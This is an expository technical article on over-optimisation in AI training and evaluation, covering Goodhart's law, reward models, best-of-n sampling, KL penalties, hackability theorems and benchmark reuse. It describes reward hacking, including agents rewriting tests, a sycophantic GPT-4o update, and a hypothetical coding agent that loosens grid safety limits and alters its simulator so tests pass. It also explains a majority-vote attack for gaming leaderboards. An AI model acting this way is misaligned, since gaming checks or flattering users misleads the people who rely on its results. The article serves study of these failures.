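# Over-optimisation against known tests and proxies in AI evaluation

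## True quality, measured scores and optimisation pressure

In AI training and evaluation, over-optimisation means pushing a system to score higher on a measurable stand-in for quality after the quality itself has peaked. Developers rely on stand-ins because people take a long time to judge what developers want from a model, such as helpful answers or working software. A score from another model, a suite of automatic tests or a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) is much quicker to get. Developers often use the same score first to improve the system and then to report how good it is.

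WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered questions with the help of a web browser, wrote 64 answers to a question, and the system returned the one that a second model scored highest. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, this did better than a version of WebGPT trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites. Even choosing among four answers significantly raised people's preference for the result.

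OpenAI wanted answers with high true quality, meaning that people would find them helpful and accurate after checking them carefully. The second model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true quality. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone has selected or trained on the proxy, measured here by the number of draws, 64. With 64,000 draws, the scorer would be as fallible as before, but its mistakes would matter more, because every extra draw is another chance to find either an excellent answer or a mediocre one that the scorer overrates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this effect in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic predicted scores as the pool grew.

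This general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. Goodhart did not write the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places that sentence on page 308 of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities, in a remark on examination performance. Strathern was citing Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

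The adage is a rather blunt guide to AI evaluation because it doesn't specify how much pressure a measure can stand, or whether the target merely becomes less informative or starts doing damage. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate several mechanisms behind the adage and apply the term where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which are very different outcomes for anyone deciding when to stop.

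### Reward models and reinforcement learning

The scorer in the WebGPT case was a reward model, a model trained on comparisons of responses to predict which one people would prefer. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person comparing them preferred the second answer.

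From many such pairs the reward model learns to give each response a number, r, whose differences predict people's choices. The standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A leads by one point, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. Adding five points to every response's score would not change these predictions, so the scores have no natural zero, and researchers have to put them on a common scale with true quality before comparing the two. The example also shows how a proxy can go wrong. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than the other answer, and one comparison is not enough to tell which of these features led to the preference. If people's choices in the training data happen to favour longer answers, the reward model will learn to give longer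 answers higher scores.

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to change the answering model itself. The model being optimised is called the policy, because what matters about it is its distribution over possible responses or actions. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Liu and colleagues warn that, with an imperfect reward model, the policy may drift far from where it began and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Developers therefore commonly maximise

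average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy),

where the second term is a penalty for drift and τ sets its price.

A proxy can also be an ordinary program. Developers train models using mathematics checkers and unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code gives the expected output. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such checks look objective but reward the final result however the model reached it. In reward hacking, a policy exploits a flaw in its reward or tests to score well without doing the task. Examples in their survey range from needlessly long answers to agents that rewrite the tests.

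### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

WebGPT uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it produces a new policy because the selected responses have a different distribution from the model's original responses.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting policy. For each response drawn from the optimised policy, one divides its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, in units called nats. Two identical policies are zero nats apart. In a special case given by OpenAI, one draws from the starting policy until a response falls in a chosen set, and the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that set's probability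 under the starting policy. Ten nats is then like accepting only responses of a kind that the starting policy produces about once in 22,000 draws.

For best-of-n sampling the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the probability that a fresh draw from the starting policy scores below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the best draw has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is the ratio of new to old probability in the definition. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best draw, log u averages −1/n, so the whole expression averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

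| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent to accepting about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1 draw in 2 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 | 1 draw in 24 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 1 draw in 370 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1 draw in 22,000 |

The two largest values come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which proposed a curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples added only about four nats. Because growth is so slow, developers who want more than a few nats of pressure usually turn to reinforcement learning.

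Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling gives an upper bound, not an exact value. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a scorer that prefers 1. With ten draws the winner is almost certainly 1, and the true KL divergence is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. The true value never exceeds log 2 however many draws are taken, but the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its n draws, which is normally the case for paragraph-long answers but often not for one-word answers.

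A second caution is that KL divergence can mislead when used to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using it to compare the two. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without adding optimisation pressure, and a tiny but well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. For a public benchmark, KL divergence is of little use, and the number of submissions or model variants tried is a more natural measure of pressure.

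### A widening gap and falling quality

The proxy gap is the proxy score minus true quality, with both on the same scale. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their gap has the opposite sign.) The gap usually widens as optimisation pressure rises. A widening gap does not prove that optimisation has begun to do harm, although many writers treat it as proof.

Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random error, with both quality and error normally distributed around zero, and true quality has four times the variance of the error. A response that scores 5 on the proxy then has an expected true quality of 4, and one that scores 10 has an expected true quality of 8. The gap between score and expected quality doubles from 1 to 2, but expected quality also doubles. Gao and colleagues show that under these assumptions expected true quality always rises with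 the proxy score, so someone who stopped selecting because the gap was growing would miss real improvement. However, the proxy score overstates that improvement and should not be used to report it.

In the other pattern, true quality falls. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe how this can happen even with a reward model that is right more often than not. If correct answers have an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, a correct answer outscores a wrong one about 73% of the time, so a few draws help. But the highest score among many draws depends more on the spread than on the average, which favours the wrong answers. By their approximate formula, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around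 3,000 draws. Beyond that, more sampling keeps raising the proxy score but makes a correct final answer less likely, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

True quality can also plateau, so that more pressure neither helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Which version applies can depend on how true quality is defined. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes its unit tests. Some wrong programs pass, and resampling cannot make a passing program any less likely to be wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power one uses. If wrong programs that pass are penalised, rather than just counted as missed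 successes, true quality eventually falls with more attempts, and the best number of attempts is often below ten.

Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may improve its reward model score even on prompts it wasn't trained on, because the flaw is in what the score measures. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not expose the problem.

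Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Part of the training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in trial comparisons, but expert testers said that it "felt off". The episode fits the second pattern, but OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy in deployment, so nobody can say when quality began to fall during training. To locate a peak, researchers need a measure of true quality at every level of pressure. In experiments, they often use a fixed reward model, called a gold reward model, as a stand-in for true quality.

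### Why a public score and a fresh score differ

For public benchmarks, true quality usually means accuracy on fresh cases from the same population as the test. Researchers can estimate it by building a new test and running old models on it. A model's scores on the two tests will differ somewhat by chance. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the 95% margin for a test of 10,000 images at no more than one percentage point either way. A larger difference has four possible sources.

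Adaptive overfitting is fitting the chance features of a particular test set through repeated feedback from it. It can happen even if the items stay hidden, because the scores alone carry information about them. Suppose a developer tests 100 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,000 items and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling applied to models instead of answers. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 83%, and a developer who publishes it reports a three-point gain that does not exist.

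Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. A model trained on the questions and answers can reproduce them on its first attempt at the test, without any feedback. A developer who collects web text on a large scale may contaminate a model without knowing it.

Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of test cases that changes scores without any gaming. If the builders of a new test happen to accept slightly harder photographs than those in the old one, every model's score will drop, even if its developers never looked at the old test.

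Faulty test items have wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or checks that accept bad work. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. The public score may therefore be too high or too low, and a model can raise it by learning to match the errors.

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between an old and a new test score into an adaptivity gap (between the old score and accuracy in the population behind the old test), a distribution gap (between accuracy in that population and accuracy in the one behind the new test) and sampling error. They treat training directly on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity, so contamination belongs in the adaptivity gap. They point out that there is no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap with a single model. Comparing models from different years helps,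 because later models should show a larger adaptivity gap if researchers have been fitting the test all along. The breakdown has no separate term for faulty items, and a new test built by the same flawed method can reproduce the old faults and show no difference in scores.

A held-out test is one whose items and results played no part in building or choosing the model. It guards against adaptive overfitting and contamination, but it does not fix a bad answer key. Benchmark gaming is the broader term for raising a benchmark score without a matching rise in true quality. The term applies regardless of intent, and it covers the developer with 100 variants.

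Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theory can show under what assumptions true quality must rise, level off or fall, but not whether a given proxy meets those assumptions. Controlled experiments can vary the optimisation pressure, or deliberately introduce contamination or faulty items, and measure the effect, usually using an artificial version of true quality. Replication on a fresh test can show how much of a published score survives, but it is hard to tell whether a drop comes from adaptive overfitting or distribution shift. Observation of leaderboards and released products can show what developers do when money and reputation depend on the score, but an independent measure of true quality is seldom available.

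## The theory of selecting on an imperfect measure

Selecting on an imperfect measure always wastes some effort, because it partly selects for error instead of quality. It does harm only under further conditions, such as when some errors are enormous or when poor responses have larger errors than good ones. Theorists have worked out several such cases exactly, but some of their assumptions fit language models much better than others.

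### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant consider someone who cares about a goal, can observe only a metric, and keeps the options whose metric exceeds a threshold. They distinguish four ways the link between metric and goal can break, and note that several often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the measure. An option with a very high score is probably both good and lucky, so its quality is predictably lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players.

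Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its highest readings go with more damage than the ordinary pattern would suggest. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher. Optimising against it will lengthen answers well past the point where length helps.

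Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the system instead of only selecting from it. Pupils' marks on two tests may correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, a mark on one test predicts the other less well. If the teacher simply alters the marks, the correlation disappears completely.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI example would be a policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not hold for more capable models.

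*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect doesn't resemble what the original law was about. The second objection is somewhat persuasive, because regressional Goodhart is only wasteful on its own. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for the noise. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system gets more powerful.

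### Independent normal noise

The earlier example of a proxy made up of quality plus independent normal error follows from a general formula. Write the proxy as P = X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is the noise, both with mean zero, and define

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The covariance of X with P is Var(X), because the noise contributes nothing to it, and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z). The quantity X − kP therefore has covariance Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0 with P. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the average of X − kP is zero whatever the value of P. It follows that

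expected X given P = k × P.

If the means are not zero, the same formula relates the proxy's excess over its mean to the expected excess in quality.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, the proxy, which is their sum, has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6. Quality's share of the proxy's variance, k, is one half, so that response's expected quality is about 2.3. If the noise has a variance of 4 instead, the proxy's standard deviation is 2.24 and k is one fifth.

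| Variance of noise | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The noisiest scorer produces the highest winning score but the worst winner, so a developer who compared scorers by their winning scores would choose the wrong one.

Even so, more selection never lowers expected quality here, because k does not depend on the number of draws and the expected best score rises with every extra draw. With unit variances, going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to about 3.4, a small gain for a thousand times as many draws. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, so at least one assumption must fail for real reward models. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

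### Heavy-tailed error

The assumption of normal noise matters because it makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose one response has a quality of 1 and another a quality of 0, and a developer keeps only responses scoring above some threshold. The table shows the better response's chance of passing divided by the worse one's, for three kinds of independent noise. The normal noise has a variance of 1, the exponential noise has a mean of 1, and the power-law noise exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

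| Threshold | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normal noise, a good response's advantage over a bad one in passing the threshold grows as the threshold rises. With exponential noise, the advantage stays the same. With power-law noise, it disappears, because almost every response that passes a high enough threshold does so through a huge error, and bad responses are about as likely to have one as good responses.

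El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed these cases for a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, expected quality rises and then stays flat as selection gets stronger. With power-law error, it rises, then drops sharply and ends at the average for unselected responses. The gains from selection are therefore lost in the power-law case, but the developer ends up no worse off than at the start as long as the error is independent of quality.

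Quality can begin to drop even under mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% may be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that quality has an upper limit. In one of their examples where both quality and the error have heavy tails, the drop began much later, at about the top one in four million. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy remains an excellent guide even under extreme selection.

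Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to limit the effect of reward-model errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the starting policy, so that rewards above one million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. A second policy produces such rewards once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves the same. Its average reward is at least 10 points higher, because a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million is worth 10. The KL divergence is roughly 1/100,000 times the logarithm of 10¹³ (the factor by which the rare responses have become more common), or 0.0003 nats. With rarer and larger rewards, the average reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. True quality hardly changes, since 99,999 responses in 100,000 are the same as before.

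Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although it means only that the policy is no better than the starting one. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises expected quality without limit.

They then looked at the tails of the rewards given by two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. Both models' rewards for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly for Starling. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write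 this string that changing it to do so 1% of the time would make it diverge from the original by more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Heavy tails are probably not the main reason quality falls when developers optimise against reward models like these, although two small models are weak evidence and light-tailed rewards do not strictly prove light-tailed errors. Heavy tails are a more realistic worry for rewards such as trading profits, which are known for extreme gains and losses. The mechanism cannot operate when the reward has an upper limit, as with the share of unit tests passed.

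### Error that depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspect that what fails in practice is independence. They give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad responses. For mediocre responses, with a quality between −1 and 1, the scorer makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and no tail is heavy. Keeping responses that score at least 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the bar to 3 reduces it to about 0.34, because mediocre responses with a lucky error now outnumber excellent ones by 37 to 1. (At extreme thresholds the average creeps up towards 1, and not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues have it, but it never grows without limit as it would with independent error.)

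El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail for worse options. The highest scores then come from the worst options, and expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system is less contrived. Its measure of user satisfaction underestimated how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already watched. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which many developers would find reassuring. The version with the highest measured score, about 61,100, had a true score of only 986. The highest true score of any version was about 56,500. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

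For language models, the theory's least plausible assumption is that a measure's errors are independent of true quality. A reward model that overrates long or confident answers will make its largest errors on answers with few other merits, and optimisation will select those answers.

### The geometry of policies and early stopping

Quality can fall even when the proxy contains no noise. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Each policy is represented by a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces and no dents. Average reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the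 angle between two directions measures how much two reward functions disagree.

A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. A cleaning robot can spend up to one day in total on vacuuming and washing windows. The proxy gives 2 points for a full day of vacuuming and 1 for a full day of windows, while the true reward gives 1 and 2, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The robot starts idle, and its schedule always changes in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which adds two minutes of vacuuming for every minute of windows. Both scores rise until the day is full, when the proxy is 1.67 and the true reward is 1.33. After that, the proxy can rise only if vacuuming replaces windows. When the robot vacuums all day, the proxy is 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

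The fall comes from hitting a limit, the length of the day. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a related problem, in which the proxy leaves out some things people value. Karwowski and colleagues found a fall in 19.3% of 30,400 runs in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. That percentage depends on the mix of environments and rewards they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often AI training goes wrong.

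They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction vector.

In the robot example, the vector has a length of 2.24 and sin θ is 0.6, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance until the day is full and by 0.71 afterwards, which is below the threshold, so the robot stops at the right moment.

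In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ would start to fall. If the robot's owner agreed with the proxy, stopping would leave the robot at 1.67 when it could have reached 2.

The geometry applies to language models in principle, since they choose from finitely many tokens in finitely many contexts. The stopping rule is far harder to apply, because nobody can compute the frequencies for every possible text, and estimates from samples may be noisy and take a lot of computation. Developers would also need a reliable value for θ, and if they set it too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

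### Proxies that nobody can hack

A developer could avoid these calculations with a proxy that was safe to optimise without limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and a policy that does better on the proxy never does worse on the true reward.

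Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic higher than cleaning both other rooms. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't.

Counting two rooms out of three is no longer enough when the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 points on both the proxy and the true measure. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true measure. The proxy therefore gives the worse policy a higher score.

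Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the policies to those that are close to optimal, or close to deterministic, does not avoid the problem.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, where an unhackable proxy that differs non-trivially from the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one straight line in the space of frequencies. On a line, every reward function that distinguishes between the policies at all must rank them in one order or its exact reverse, so a proxy can only agree or disagree completely with the true reward.

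The negative theorem does not strictly apply to language models, even though they choose their tokens at random, because a network of fixed size cannot produce every possible policy and a computer can store only a finite number of different networks. This is of little practical help, because the method in the proof starts from the true reward, which the developer lacks.

A more serious limitation is the definition itself, under which a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising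 the proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start. By this definition, the robot that vacuums all day is not hacking its reward, because its owner still prefers it to an idle one.

### When strong optimisation is catastrophic

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask whether optimisation could leave people far worse off than if they had never used the system. They model an agent that knows its environment and picks, from all possible policies, the one with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes and never changes.

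They compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, with terrible results for people. Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two levels. Under their assumptions, a proxy keeps the agent above the threshold only if it carries enough information about what people want:

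bits of information ≥ (1/a) × D(s, b).

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried. The safety threshold is s, and b is slightly above the value obtained by maximising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The requirement grows when safe outcomes are rare, because they are harder to specify. It also grows when every individual outcome is hard to attain, because the designer has to specify many alternatives.

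The bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With s = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million chance of attaining any given outcome, it is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons would be needed, which is laborious but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers, in which describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a safe plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

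Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This describes human preferences poorly, and reward models work only because similar responses tend to have similar value. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement may still be enormous if all outcomes in a group are about equally attainable. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a similar model to bound the gain in quality in terms of the amount of preference data and the KL divergence.

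Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could forbid these tricks but could not list every such trick in advance.

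The same model supports a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. However few bits the designer supplies, the agent can do better than an uninformed policy with some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law, but it does not specify the right level. Current training methods already limit optimisation through KL penalties and early stopping. The theorem about catastrophe therefore describes a danger that grows as agents become more capable and developers relax those limits, rather than the expected result of training a language model today.

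*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in specifying what people value, however small, allows for a catastrophic proxy. But the proof uses an unnatural proxy, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one like it.

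## The theory of reusing a test

Even a test with secret items and a perfect answer key can become less reliable with reuse, through adaptive overfitting. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how quickly this happens and how to slow it down. Here, optimisation pressure is the number of submissions, k.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose that developers finish all their models before anyone runs the test, and that its n items are independent draws from the population of possible cases. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how often a single score can be far from the truth:

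chance of an error larger than ε ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

To get within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which takes about 4,600 items. With k models, the chance that at least one score is badly wrong is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the resulting bound:

chance that any of k errors is larger than ε ≤ 2k e^(−2ε²n).

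Scoring 1,000 models at the same precision takes about 13,200 items, and scoring a million takes about 21,900. Each thousandfold increase in the number of models, k, adds only about 8,600 items, because the required test size grows with the logarithm of k. On a test with a fixed number of items, n, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n).

### How scores leak information

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the test items. If a developer builds a second model after seeing the first one's score, the second model depends on the items through that score.

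One can try to rescue the argument by applying the bound to every model the developer might have submitted. On 1,000 items a score can take 1,001 values, so even a developer with a fixed plan for responding to each score might submit any of 1,001 second models, about a million third models and about a billion fourth models. The logarithm of the number of possible models grows in proportion to k, so the possible error, ignoring a logarithmic factor, is √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

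*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives an extreme case with only two queries. If the first answer reveals the whole data set, the second query can be the average of a function that equals 1 on those data points and 0 everywhere else. That average is 1 on the test and close to 0 in the population. The survey also shows that scoring each submission on its own share of the items doesn't improve the worst case. If k submissions split n items equally, each share holds n/k items and the expected error is about √(k log k / n).

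### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that makes the error grow as √(k/n). If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, every model has a true accuracy of 50%. An attacker submits 400 random lists of answers to this test and sees their scores. If a list scores below half, the attacker flips all its answers, which turns 48% into 52%.

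The scores of random lists have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. After the flips, every list scores at least 50%, and the average is about 51.3%. Each list is therefore right on any given item with a probability of about 0.513. The attacker now answers each item by a majority vote of the 400 lists. The number of correct votes averages 205, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right on about 69% of the items. In general,

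expected test score = Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table compares the vote with simply keeping the best of the random lists, which uses no feedback to build anything new.

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 55% | 84% | 50% |

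Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them. This wastes half the submissions, so 400 submissions would produce a score of about 64%. They simulated the attack on 12,000 labels under the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The attacker's score rose with the number of submissions on the 4,000 labels used for the public leaderboard, but stayed close to chance on the other 8,000.

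Rounding the scores is a weak defence. The attack still works if each reported score is wrong by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. With 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points, far more than the error from Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places. Limiting the number of rounds of feedback would not help either, unless the limit was one, because only the final vote depends on earlier scores.

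A well-meaning analyst can make much the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each described by 10,000 numbers that were pure noise. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small. The classifier then took a vote of the 500 that were most strongly correlated with the label in the training data. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples and 50% on fresh ones. The analyst had checked the variables against the held-out data as a precaution, so those data could no longer give a fair estimate of the classifier's accuracy. An AI agent that keeps revising a program to raise its test score uses feedback in a similar way.

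### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to let the analyst consult the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Thresholdout compares each model's average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data.

- If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
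- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random. Someone whose models do well on both sets therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out items, however many models they check. If their models overfit the training data, they get useful but noisy corrections, and only a limited number of them. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n².

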